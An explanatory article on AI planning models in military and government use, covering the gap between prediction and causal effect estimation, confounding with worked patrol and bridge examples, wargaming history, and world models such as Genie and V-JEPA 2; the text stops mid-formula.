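# AI that predicts the consequences of actions: its use and reliability in military and government planning

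## What is an AI system predicting when it helps to plan?

A planning model is a computer model that predicts what will follow from a proposed action in a given situation. It might predict how long a port will stay shut if a navy mines its approaches, or how many patients will have to wait if a hospital closes a ward. Some planning models learn from data, and programmers write others by hand. Commanders, managers and officials use them to compare options before committing to one.

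Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people meet describes what is already in the data, for instance by finding vehicles in aerial photographs or picking out suspicious insurance claims, rather than predicting the consequences of actions. In *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, written for a NATO audience, Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit of the Dutch research organisation TNO separate "sensing" from "plan generation". Sensing is mostly pattern recognition in large amounts of data, while plan generation is the search for actions that lead to a wanted situation or avoid an unwanted one. A buyer can infer little about plan generation from a good record at sensing, because the two jobs need different data.

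### One bridge, three questions

Suppose a satellite photographs a bridge that an opposing army uses to truck supplies across a river. A commander is thinking of destroying the bridge. The staff might ask whether a convoy is on it, whether one will cross tomorrow, and whether the supplies will still arrive if the commander destroys the bridge.

Spotting the convoy is classification. A classifier is a model that assigns a label, here "convoy" or "no convoy", to data already in hand. To build one, engineers collect training data, the examples from which a model learns. Here, these are thousands of overhead photographs of bridges, each with the correct label. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions, and its outputs are inaccurate at first. It learns only in the sense that a training program compares each output with the correct label, measures the error,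 and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it, repeating this until further passes bring little improvement. The engineers then test the model on photographs held back from training and count its mistakes.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give a medical parallel in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. For Google's algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, 54 ophthalmologists classified more than 120,000 images. They write that a computer can do the rest of such a task once people have supplied a large set of inputs with their outputs, an algorithm that maps inputs to outputs, and a measure of how well the mapping works.

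Predicting whether a convoy will cross the bridge tomorrow requires a passive forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if everyone keeps acting as they did in the data. The training data are a dated log of crossings, perhaps with the weather and the intensity of the fighting on each day. Nobody has to label the log by hand, because each day's entry shows whether the previous day's forecast was right. If convoys crossed on 27 of the last 30 days, even a crude model will predict well as long as the bridge stands and nobody gives the drivers a reason to take another road.

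Destroying the bridge gives them one, and the log does not contain a single day without a bridge. What the commander needs to know is the effect of an action: the difference between what happens if someone takes the action and what would have happened without it. With invented figures for daily deliveries:

effect = (tonnes if the commander destroys the bridge) − (tonnes if the commander leaves it standing) = 400 − 600 = −200

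Both figures are for the same river in the same week, so the staff can observe at most one of them. If the commander strikes, they can count the 400 tonnes but will never see the 600. If the commander holds back, they see only the 600, and if the commander mines the road instead, neither outcome occurs. An unseen figure is a counterfactual, the outcome that would have followed from an action nobody took. *Causal Interventional Prediction System for Robust and Explainable Effect Forecasting* (2024) illustrates this with medication records, which show how patients fared on the treatment they received but not how they would have fared on another.

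The effect of an action may still be unknown after the event. Suppose the commander strikes and deliveries drop to 400 tonnes a day. The strike may have reduced deliveries by 200 tonnes a day, or it may have had no effect because the enemy was running out of fuel and deliveries would have dropped to 400 anyway. The truck count is the same in both cases. A classification can be checked against a label and a forecast against the next morning's deliveries, but a wrong estimate of an effect can go unnoticed indefinitely.

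Records of many comparable bridges, some attacked and some spared, would help. They would be most useful if the targets had been chosen at random, because otherwise confounding (a common cause of the action and the outcome, such as heavy fighting nearby) can make the comparison misleading. Without such records, the staff need to know how the supply system works, for example whether trucks can ford the river or whether the enemy has pontoons.

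A longer log of crossings would not help. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a short proposition about why. Take two possible states of the world, s₁ and s₂, and let P(s) be the probability distribution of the data that a state generates. Let τ(s) be the quantity that somebody wants to know. If

P(s₁) = P(s₂) but τ(s₁) ≠ τ(s₂),

then no method of estimation can close in on the right answer in both states, however much data of that kind arrives. The proof is simple. With enough data the estimate would have to be almost certain to lie close to τ(s₁) and, on the very same data, almost certain to lie close to τ(s₂), and it cannot be close to both.

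In the river example, suppose that loaded trucks can use a ford upstream in world s₁, but the ford is too deep for them in world s₂. Every convoy uses the bridge while it stands, so the log of crossings is the same in both worlds, however long it is kept. But destroying the bridge would cut enemy deliveries by 200 tonnes a day in s₁ and by all 600 in s₂. Sending a scout to measure the ford would tell planners more about which world they are in than another ten years of crossing records.

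Statisticians use the word "prediction" for different tasks. Hernán and colleagues divide data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Their "prediction" includes both classifiers and passive forecasts, because both map known inputs to outputs. Only the question about destroying the bridge calls for counterfactual prediction. A vendor who advertises "predictive AI" may therefore be offering a classifier, a passive forecast or a counterfactual prediction.

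### State, action, outcome, objective

In a planning problem, the state is the set of facts at a given moment that affect what happens next, such as the condition of the bridge, the depth of the ford, the number of working trucks and the stocks on the far bank. A satellite photograph shows only part of the state. An action is anything the planner could do, including nothing. The outcome is the result the planner cares about, stated with a unit and a date, such as tonnes delivered over the next seven days. "The enemy is weakened" is too vague, because two people could watch the same week of events and disagree about whether it had happened.

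The objective is the rule for ranking outcomes. The commander may want to minimise the tonnes delivered, or to minimise them while still letting ambulances cross the river, and these two rules may favour different plans. A planning model predicts outcomes, but people have to supply the objective. Sosa and Betancourt treat decision as a separate task from both prediction and causal inference, and they argue that more computing power cannot by itself determine which consequences matter or who is responsible for the choice.

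In military planning, a course of action is a candidate plan, usually made up of several actions, that the staff compare with others before the commander chooses. One course of action might be to strike the bridge on Monday night and then attack the trucks that queue at the ford. Another might be to spare the bridge and strike the depot behind it. A planning model can simulate such a plan step by step, using each predicted state as the input for the next step. One simulated run is called a rollout, and a search program can compare the rollouts of a great many plans.

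### Four kinds of planning model

The oldest kind is the simulator with written rules, a program that computes how a situation develops using rules people have written down. It needs a starting state, a planned action and numbers to put into the rules. For example, 20 trucks that carry 10 tonnes each and need eight hours for a round trip over the bridge can each make three trips a day, delivering 600 tonnes in total. The ford stretches the round trip to twelve hours, which leaves two trips and 400 tonnes. The figures in the bridge example come from this calculation. Anyone can see that the answer assumes no truck breaks down, the drivers work around the clock, and the enemy does not build a pontoon bridge.

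A simulator can be close to perfect when the written rules are complete. Hernán and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where the rules and the position on the board determine the result of every move, so the difference between prediction and causal inference doesn't matter for the decision. Supply lines and job markets have no such complete set of rules. To model one particular real system closely, an engineer can build a digital twin, a simulator that is kept up to date with data from that system.

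A statistical estimate gives the size of an action's effect without describing the steps that lead to it. Analysts calculate it from a table of past cases that records the action, the outcome, and the circumstances that may have influenced both. They also need knowledge from outside the table to decide which circumstances to adjust for. The result is typically an average, such as how far deliveries fell after attacks on bridges of a certain type. Hernán and colleagues describe estimating the average effect of one treatment on one outcome as a relatively modest goal, which epidemiologists settle for because they do not understand the whole system well enough to reproduce it. The average may also be a poor prediction for a bridge with a ford nearby if most of the bridges in the table had none.

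A world model is a planning model that has learned from data how an environment changes in response to actions. Engineers train it on sequences that show a state, an action and the state that followed. Given a current observation and a proposed action, it then predicts the next state. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes one family that generates video. If a player has just turned left, the model produces the next frame, then uses that frame as part of the input for the following one. Programmers do not give it formulas for gravity or light. Other world models predict a compact mathematical summary of the scene instead of images.

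The scarce ingredient is the record of actions. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, note that developers cannot scrape robot trajectories or the logs of vehicle fleets from the web as they did with text. Tran's examples suggest a partial way around the shortage. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 infers the actions from changes between the frames of unlabelled video, and V-JEPA 2, after training on large amounts of video, needed just 62 hours of robot data before it could plan how to handle objects that were new to it. Those are virtual worlds and robot arms, though, where the same few kinds of motion recur endlessly. A supply network under attack does not repeat itself thousands of times in front of a camera. Zhang and colleagues themselves class a general-purpose world model, one reliable enough for planning across many real settings, as a matter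 for research. (Defence papers sometimes use the term in another sense. For Kerbusch and colleagues the "World Model" is the common operational picture, the shared account of where everyone is and what they are doing, which may exist only in an officer's head.)

The newest kind is a language model, the type of system behind chatbots. A planner describes the river, the armies and the proposed strike in ordinary prose and asks the model to play out what happens next. Because the model was trained to predict what comes next in text, it produces a plausible continuation, perhaps one in which the opposing supply officer sends for pontoons. A large part of its appeal is that it will respond to questions for which no simulator has rules, such as those about morale or an ally's parliament. But it has learned from what people have written about armies and rivers, and nothing in that training ties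 its story to the number of tonnes that would cross this river.

Planners can combine the four. A language model might choose the enemy's moves, for instance, while a simulator with written rules counts the trucks.

### Wargames and simulations

A wargame is an exercise in which people or AI players make decisions for opposing sides and see the results. Writers often use the word interchangeably with "simulation", and NATO defines a war game as a simulation of a military operation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) quotes that definition but prefers another, because NATO's leaves out the players' decisions. Appleget's *An Introduction to Wargaming and Modeling and Simulation* similarly distinguishes wargames, which are used to study how people decide, from computer simulations, which are used to study the aspects of combat that analysts can quantify.

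In a wargame about the bridge, an officer playing the enemy's supply commander learns that the bridge is gone and must decide how to respond. She might send the trucks to the ford, or she might give up on that part of the front and attack somewhere else, which nobody on the other side had considered. A simulation would take her decision as an input and compute how many tonnes of supplies get through.

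Someone still has to decide what results from the players' moves, which wargamers call adjudication. An umpire may do it by judgement, with or without dice, or leave it to a computer. This is where simulations most often enter wargames. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) suggests running simulations of likely engagements in advance, so that adjudicators have a range of probable results to draw on during play, but objects to handing the whole job to a model. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar all work in the War Gaming Department of the US Naval War College, so they are defending their own craft, but they also write that a wargame is not a predictive model and yields no statistically significant forecast of a conflict.

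The UK Ministry of Defence agrees, although it published its handbook to help reinvigorate wargaming. Different players make different choices from the same starting position, so no game repeats exactly, and a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. For example, a wargame might show that the enemy could abandon the sector, but it cannot provide a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

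A war game can still produce a figure that nobody had asked for. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The British Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Someone with a list of available ships could presumably have worked this out without a game, but it seems that nobody had tried.

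### Origins

Military planners were playing out plans on paper long before computers. According to Tolk and Lademan's *Prologue to Wargaming and Simulation*, Baron von Reisswitz introduced the *Kriegsspiel* (wargame) to the Prussian General Staff in 1811, and his son improved it in 1824 with paper maps, unit markers and proper rule books. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik gave a general account of what a planning model does. He proposed that people think in three steps: they translate outside events into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and translate the result back into a prediction about the world. Someone with a "small-scale model" of reality and of their own possible actions can test a bridge design mentally, instead of sending a train over one full-size bridge after another to see which hold. Craik added that any such model must break down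 somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. By then, operational research, the application of scientific analysis to military operations, was becoming more common. The UK Ministry of Defence lists its perceived success among the reasons armed forces played fewer wargames after the Second World War. According to the Naval Postgraduate School in California, people who speak of a wargame's rules today usually assume that they are in computer code, although a human umpire can still apply them by hand.

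## Why is predicting the effect of an action harder than classifying data?

Suppose an army records, for each district in a province, whether its soldiers patrolled there last month and whether insurgents attacked. How often insurgents attacked the districts that had patrols is a different question from how often they would attack if the army sent patrols, though the two sound alike.

Anyone can find out what happened by counting rows in the log. Statisticians write the answer as P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y (here an attack) in cases where somebody observed X (here a patrol). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a different expression, P(Y | do(X)), for what would happen if the army sent patrols. It means the probability of Y if somebody imposes X, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether X happens. The effect of patrols on the probability of an attack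 is P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)).

P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given observed data X, is enough for classification or passive forecasting because nobody is intervening to change X. But a commander who chooses where to patrol changes how patrols are assigned, so P(Y | X) estimated from past patrols may be wrong even about whether patrols help or harm.

### Two hundred districts

Here is an invented log of 200 districts, half of them under high threat. Commanders send most of their patrols where they expect trouble.

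| Threat | Patrol | Districts | Attacks | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| High | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Low | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Low | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Insurgents attacked a smaller share of districts with patrols than without, both where the threat was high (40% against 60%) and where it was low (5% against 10%). Yet in total they attacked 33 of the 100 districts with patrols (32 + 1) and only 20 of the 100 without (12 + 8), which makes patrols look harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The threat level confounds the comparison here, because a high threat leads commanders to send patrols and also makes attacks more likely. Of the districts with patrols, 80% were high-threat to begin with, compared with 20% of the others.

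To remove the distortion, an analyst can work out the attack rate separately for each threat level and then weight the levels by how common they are in the whole province. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives the general formula for a case with one common cause, Z:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z

Half the districts are under high threat and half under low, so each level gets a weight of 0.5:

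with patrols: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

without patrols: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Patrols therefore reduce the attack rate by 12.5 percentage points, although in the raw totals they appeared to raise it by 13. The raw figure of 33% averages the same two rates, but with weights that reflect where commanders sent patrols (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%). Equal weights give the attack rate expected if commanders sent patrols everywhere in the province.

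### An accurate forecast and the wrong advice

Now suppose nobody recorded the threat level. A model trained on the remaining columns will forecast attacks in 33% of districts with patrols and 20% of those without. If commanders keep assigning patrols as before, these forecasts will be about right next month, and the model will pass any test on data its engineers held back from training.

Then a general asks the model how many attacks to expect if he withdraws every patrol. It predicts a rate of 20%, or 40 attacks in 200 districts, fewer than the current 53. He withdraws the patrols, and there are 70 attacks. The model would have predicted 66 attacks with patrols in every district, but the true figure is 45. It ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and no test on the old log would have revealed the error, because the districts without patrols in that log were mostly quiet.

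*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of the programs tested learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The program had learned how asthmatic patients fared under the hospitals' existing practices, but the decision to admit them depended on how they would fare if sent home.

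The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose thousands or millions of adjustable values nobody can read as rules. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each patient characteristic a visible weight. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could find the weight for asthma and change it.

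They were probably right to worry. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, adds heart disease to the list. The model had the best AUC of the five in the comparison. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so a misleading pattern about asthma would have improved the score. Recognizing the problem required medical knowledge from outside the records.

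A model's performance score can rise because its use has caused harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours. This raises the model's AUC, a measure of how well it distinguishes patients who die sooner from those who live longer.

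Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that high accuracy on past data does not guarantee that acting on the predictions will help. They also show that if a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, outcomes have not changed, so the model was useless for the treatment decision.

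### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first, association, concerns what one observation implies about another. For instance, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, concerns what will happen if someone takes an action, such as doubling a price. Sales records alone are not enough to answer this, because whatever led the shop to raise prices in the past may also have affected what customers bought. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Pearl's example is what Joe, who left college after two years, would earn if he had finished. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under action x, given that the action was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

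The patrol example shows why counterfactual questions need more than an experiment. Suppose insurgents attacked a high-threat district despite a patrol, and an inquiry wants to know whether they would have attacked without one. Suppose also that a perfect experiment confirms that 40% of such districts are attacked with patrols and 60% without. Perhaps 40% would be attacked either way, 20% only without a patrol, and the rest never. Then every attack on a district with a patrol would have happened anyway. Or perhaps 60% would be attacked only without a patrol and 40% only with one, in which case the patrols provoked every one of those attacks. Both accounts produce the same two rates. An inquiry assigning blame needs to know which account is true, though a commander setting next month's policy doesn't.

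Most machine learning is at the level of association, meaning that it learns which things tend to occur together. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says standard models can generally handle only observational questions, and a table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts learning from labelled examples on the lowest level. The same table puts multi-armed bandits, which are programs that repeatedly try several options and shift towards those with better results, one level up. They don't need to be more complex than an image classifier, because their advantage comes from taking actions and recording the results. An army can't try a thousand invasions the way a website can use such a program to try a thousand versions of a page.

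In the bridge example, the same log of crossings fitted both a river with a usable ford and one without. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of ambiguity is normal. For almost every set of causal mechanisms, in a technical sense of "almost", data from one level do not settle questions at the levels above. If people already know the mechanisms, as they sometimes do in physics, they can simulate the action directly. Otherwise they must add assumptions about what causes what.

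### What licenses a causal conclusion

The cleanest way to estimate P(Y | do(X)) is a randomised trial. Suppose the army tosses a coin for each of the 200 districts and patrols those that get heads. About 50 high-threat and 50 low-threat districts will get patrols, and insurgents will attack about 22.5% of them, against 35% of the others. The raw comparison now gives the right answer even if nobody has recorded the threat level, because the coin toss is unrelated to the threat or any other cause of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of.

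But a trial also has to assume that patrols in one district do not affect attacks in another, and insurgents can move. Suppose they would launch 60 attacks without any patrols, 30 in each half of the province. If patrols in one half merely push ten attacks into the other, the army will count 20 and 40 and conclude that patrols halve the risk, although the total is still 60. The comparison is also unreliable if officers ignore the random assignment and send soldiers to the places they are worried about. Even a sound result may not hold after the insurgents change their tactics. Often there is no trial at all. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data, and it is usually unethical to leave villages unprotected for the same reason.

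Without a trial, analysts usually adjust for confounders they have measured. The weighting of the patrol figures is one such adjustment, and it assumes that threat level is the only common cause of patrols and attacks. Pearl notes that the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption in a simple case like this one, where all three variables are linked.

Suppose that patrols have no effect. Soldiers patrol every district near their bases and no others, and insurgents prefer to attack far from the bases. They attack 40% of the high-threat districts near a base and 60% of those far away. For low-threat districts, the figures are 5% and 10%. If 80 of the high-threat districts and 20 of the low-threat ones are near a base, the log will match the table above in every cell. The same calculation will still give a benefit of 12.5 points, although the true effect is zero.

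Recording the distance to the nearest base would reveal the pattern, but it wouldn't allow the analyst to correct for it. Adjustment also requires some districts of each kind with patrols and some without, and here every district near a base has patrols. The same problem arises if commanders patrol every high-threat district, because then nobody knows what the rate there would be without patrols. Adjusting for everything in the database doesn't help either. If patrols work by encouraging villagers to report hidden weapons, comparing only districts with the same number of reports will hide part of the benefit.

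In a natural experiment, an accident or administrative rule unrelated to the outcome determines who gets the treatment. For example, if a court assigns cases to judges at random and some judges detain more defendants than others, similar people will end up in jail or at home by luck. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), cited in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used randomly assigned judges to study how detention before trial affects convictions, later crime and employment.

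For the patrols, the accident might be fog that grounds the helicopters carrying soldiers to some districts. The analyst has to assume that fog affects attacks only by stopping patrols. If fog also makes roadside bombs easier to plant, the estimate will mix the two effects. The same problem arises if judges who detain more people also treat them differently in other ways that affect later outcomes. Even when the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to cases where the accident could change whether a patrol or detention happens. Analysts can learn little from it about a defendant whom every judge would detain, or a district that soldiers always reach by road.

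### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't need all this work. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

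They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a small change in the decision is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so working it out takes a prediction of Y. The rest of the formula is the benefit that comes from changing Y, and ∂Y/∂X₀ is a causal effect. For the umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast is enough. For the rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero, because a dance that brings no rain is worth nothing. (The dancers evidently work for free.)

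Planners have to predict both events they don't influence and the effects of their own actions. An officer choosing a night for a river crossing can rely on a weather forecast, because the choice doesn't affect the weather. An officer deciding whether to bomb a bridge to stop the enemy's supplies has to predict whether the bombing would stop them.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that economists neglect umbrella problems, and their main example is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, have one of these operations each year, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested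 it on another 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

The operations look worthwhile on average, since 4.2% of patients died in that period, but the deaths were concentrated among patients the model could identify in advance. Of the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died according to the paper's table, but 56% according to its text. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients at moderate risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

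Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that pure prediction problems are rare. In their own review of applications, they found none where planners could choose the best intervention without causal modelling. A school, for example, might predict correctly that two students will drop out. If one is moving to another city and the other is struggling with the work, extra tuition will help only one of them. Decisions can also change the outcomes they rest on, as when a judge sets high bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending, and the high bail itself makes reoffending more likely. (Researchers call a prediction that alters its own outcome in this way performative.)

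They object that the model in the surgery example predicts who will die, but not who will benefit from the operation. Two patients with the same risk of death may recover at different speeds or gain different amounts from a new hip. They add that in the 10% scenario, for every futile operation avoided, about four people would lose an operation because of a wrong prediction. They concede that their objection is weaker if only the riskiest 1% are affected, though the table's figure implies that more than half of even those patients would survive the year.

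Both sides accept the formula, but Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the payoff function is known. That is reasonable for an umbrella, because everybody knows how much drier it keeps them. For surgery, the payoff includes how much the operation relieves this patient's pain, which is an effect that someone would have to estimate by the methods described above. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this objection with indirect but relevant evidence. Riskier patients had not made noticeably more visits to the doctor for joint pain, or had more physiotherapy or injections, so there is no sign that they stood to gain more from surgery. Another gap is that the simulation gives operations to people who had not had one, using a model trained only on people who had.

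How rare umbrella problems are depends on the kind of decision being studied. Wang and colleagues review only machine learning that predicts future outcomes for individual people and guides decisions about them, and they explicitly exclude traffic forecasts. They also chose their eight case studies because they were consequential. Their argument is strong for bail, hiring and child welfare, but it doesn't show that military supply decisions, such as ordering winter coats, require a causal model of the weather.

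Ranking cases by predicted risk, a common compromise, works only when the action helps most where the risk is highest. The patrol example meets this condition. The attack rate is 44% across all the high-threat districts and 9% across the low-threat ones, and a patrol lowers it by 20 percentage points in a high-threat district but by only 5 in a low-threat one. If patrols didn't deter insurgents in the worst districts, the same ranking would send every soldier to places where they achieved nothing, even if the risk forecasts were perfect.

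Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned for prediction give few useful guarantees about the influence of any single variable. Suppose an analyst estimates that one variable changes the outcome by 4 units, give or take 10. Setting that noisy estimate to zero may make the forecasts more accurate. But if the variable is the action under consideration, a reader of the model would conclude that the action has no effect, when in fact its effect is uncertain.

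*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a predictor into an office is itself an action with its own effects, even when the decision needs only a prediction, as with whether to carry an umbrella. Staff may trust the predictor, misread it or ignore it. In one large pilot, researchers randomised which caseworkers could see a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely disregarded it, so the accuracy of its suggestions could not have mattered much.

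Liu and colleagues want institutions to judge a predictor by comparing the outcomes when it is used with the outcomes under the process it replaces, or under a simple alternative such as a lottery. To test a map of predicted attacks, the army could randomly choose which provinces receive it, let commanders elsewhere assign patrols as usual, and compare the number of attacks in the two groups.

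## How does a model simulate and compare plans?

In a plan with several actions, the best second action often depends on what the first one reveals. Suppose a relief convoy has to reach a besieged town, and the enemy may have mined the valley road. The commander can send the convoy down the road at once, or send scouts first and divert the convoy through the hills if they find mines.

### The planning loop

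The loop starts with an estimate of the present state. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the company's co-founder, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, separates the state of the world from an observation, the part of it that reaches whoever has to act. The commander has drone pictures and radio reports, but not a map of the mines. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the estimate as

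s ~ q(s | h)

where h is the history of observations and actions so far. The formula gives a range of possible states with a probability for each, such as "60% clear, 40% mined", rather than a single best guess.

People or a program then propose plans, and a transition model predicts where each one leads. The model, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. If a is "send scouts", the model might give 0.6 to "the scouts report a clear road" and 0.4 to "the scouts report mines". A rollout chains these predictions together until the plan ends.

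Next, the objective gives each end state a value. In this example, the value is 1 if the convoy arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so a plan's average value is its probability of success. The commander picks a plan but carries out only its first action, observes what happens, updates the estimate of the state and runs the loop again.

### Cross now or scout first?

Say that crossing now succeeds 70% of the time. Scouts find the road clear 60% of the time, and crossing then succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise the convoy takes the detour, which succeeds 60% of the time:

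scouting first: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 57% + 24% = 81%

Scouting wins by 11 points. But if the detour succeeds only 20% of the time, the ranking reverses:

scouting first: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 57% + 8% = 65%

The break-even point is already implicit in the figures. Crossings on a clear road account for 57 of the 70 points that crossing now scores. The other 13 must come from the 40% of cases where the road isn't clear, so a convoy that drives on regardless gets through in 13/40, or 32.5%, of those cases. Scouting therefore helps only if the detour succeeds more often than that. (This assumes that the scouts are right, that they don't alert the enemy and that the delay costs nothing.)

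Replanning also matters. With the bad detour, a commander who hears about the mines can drop the original plan and drive on, which raises the chance of success from 65% back to 70%. A program that compared only the two plans as written would have missed this option.

A person can do these sums by hand, but a real plan may involve thousands of possible states at every step, so a program usually estimates each plan's chance of success by sampling. It simulates the plan many times, picks the outcome of each uncertain event at random using the transition model's probabilities, and counts the successes. With 100 of these simulations, called rollouts, for each plan, the 70% plan would beat the 81% plan by luck about 3% of the time. More rollouts reduce that risk, but they can't correct a wrong figure for the detour.

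The number of plans is a bigger problem. Ten possible actions at each of eight steps make 100 million plans, so programs have to search selectively.

### Learning what actions lead to

If scouts found the road clear on 30 of 50 similar mornings, a clerk could count those cases and estimate a 60% probability that it will be clear on the next one. Few situations repeat so closely, so engineers estimate probabilities by training a neural network on records of states, actions and results. They train it like a classifier, except that the correct answer is the next state in the record instead of a label.

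Confounding can bias such a model's predictions, as it did with the patrol records. If commanders send scouts only where they already suspect mines, and the records leave out those suspicions, the model will overestimate the danger on other roads.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, shows how to train a model when records of actions are scarce. The team first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a numerical summary of the missing parts. The network learned a good deal about how things move, but nothing about what would happen if a robot moved its arm.

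A second network was trained on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm steered by people. Each frame came with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. The action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The network learned to predict the summary of the next frame from the earlier frames, arm positions and actions. It was also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output, because errors accumulate when a model builds on its own predictions.

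The roughly 23,000 recordings include failures, and nobody had to mark which attempts succeeded. A recording of a dropped cup is as useful as one of a cup put in its place, because both show what happened after an action.

The project used more than 16,000 hours of video without recorded actions for every hour with them. Ordinary video shows what happened but usually omits the command that caused it. An army could film a road for years without recording the drivers' orders. Zhang and colleagues expect the shortage of action records to favour companies that already operate many machines, because each machine in use adds records that competitors can't obtain.

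### Predicting images or abstract states

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a generative world model that produces video at 24 frames a second in response to a user's movements. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), its scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and it can retain details for up to a minute. But it cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, agents can perform only a limited range of actions in it, and interactions between several independent agents are still a research problem. These limits matter for the convoy's commander, who would need to simulate a particular valley, many possible orders and an enemy who reacts.

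Google announced Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, in October 2026, with sound, improved physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, although Google had claimed several minutes for Genie 3. Even several minutes would cover only a small part of a convoy's day-long journey.

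Assran and colleagues argue that predicting a summary instead of a picture lets V-JEPA 2 ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, for example a cup in its new position. The program then looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

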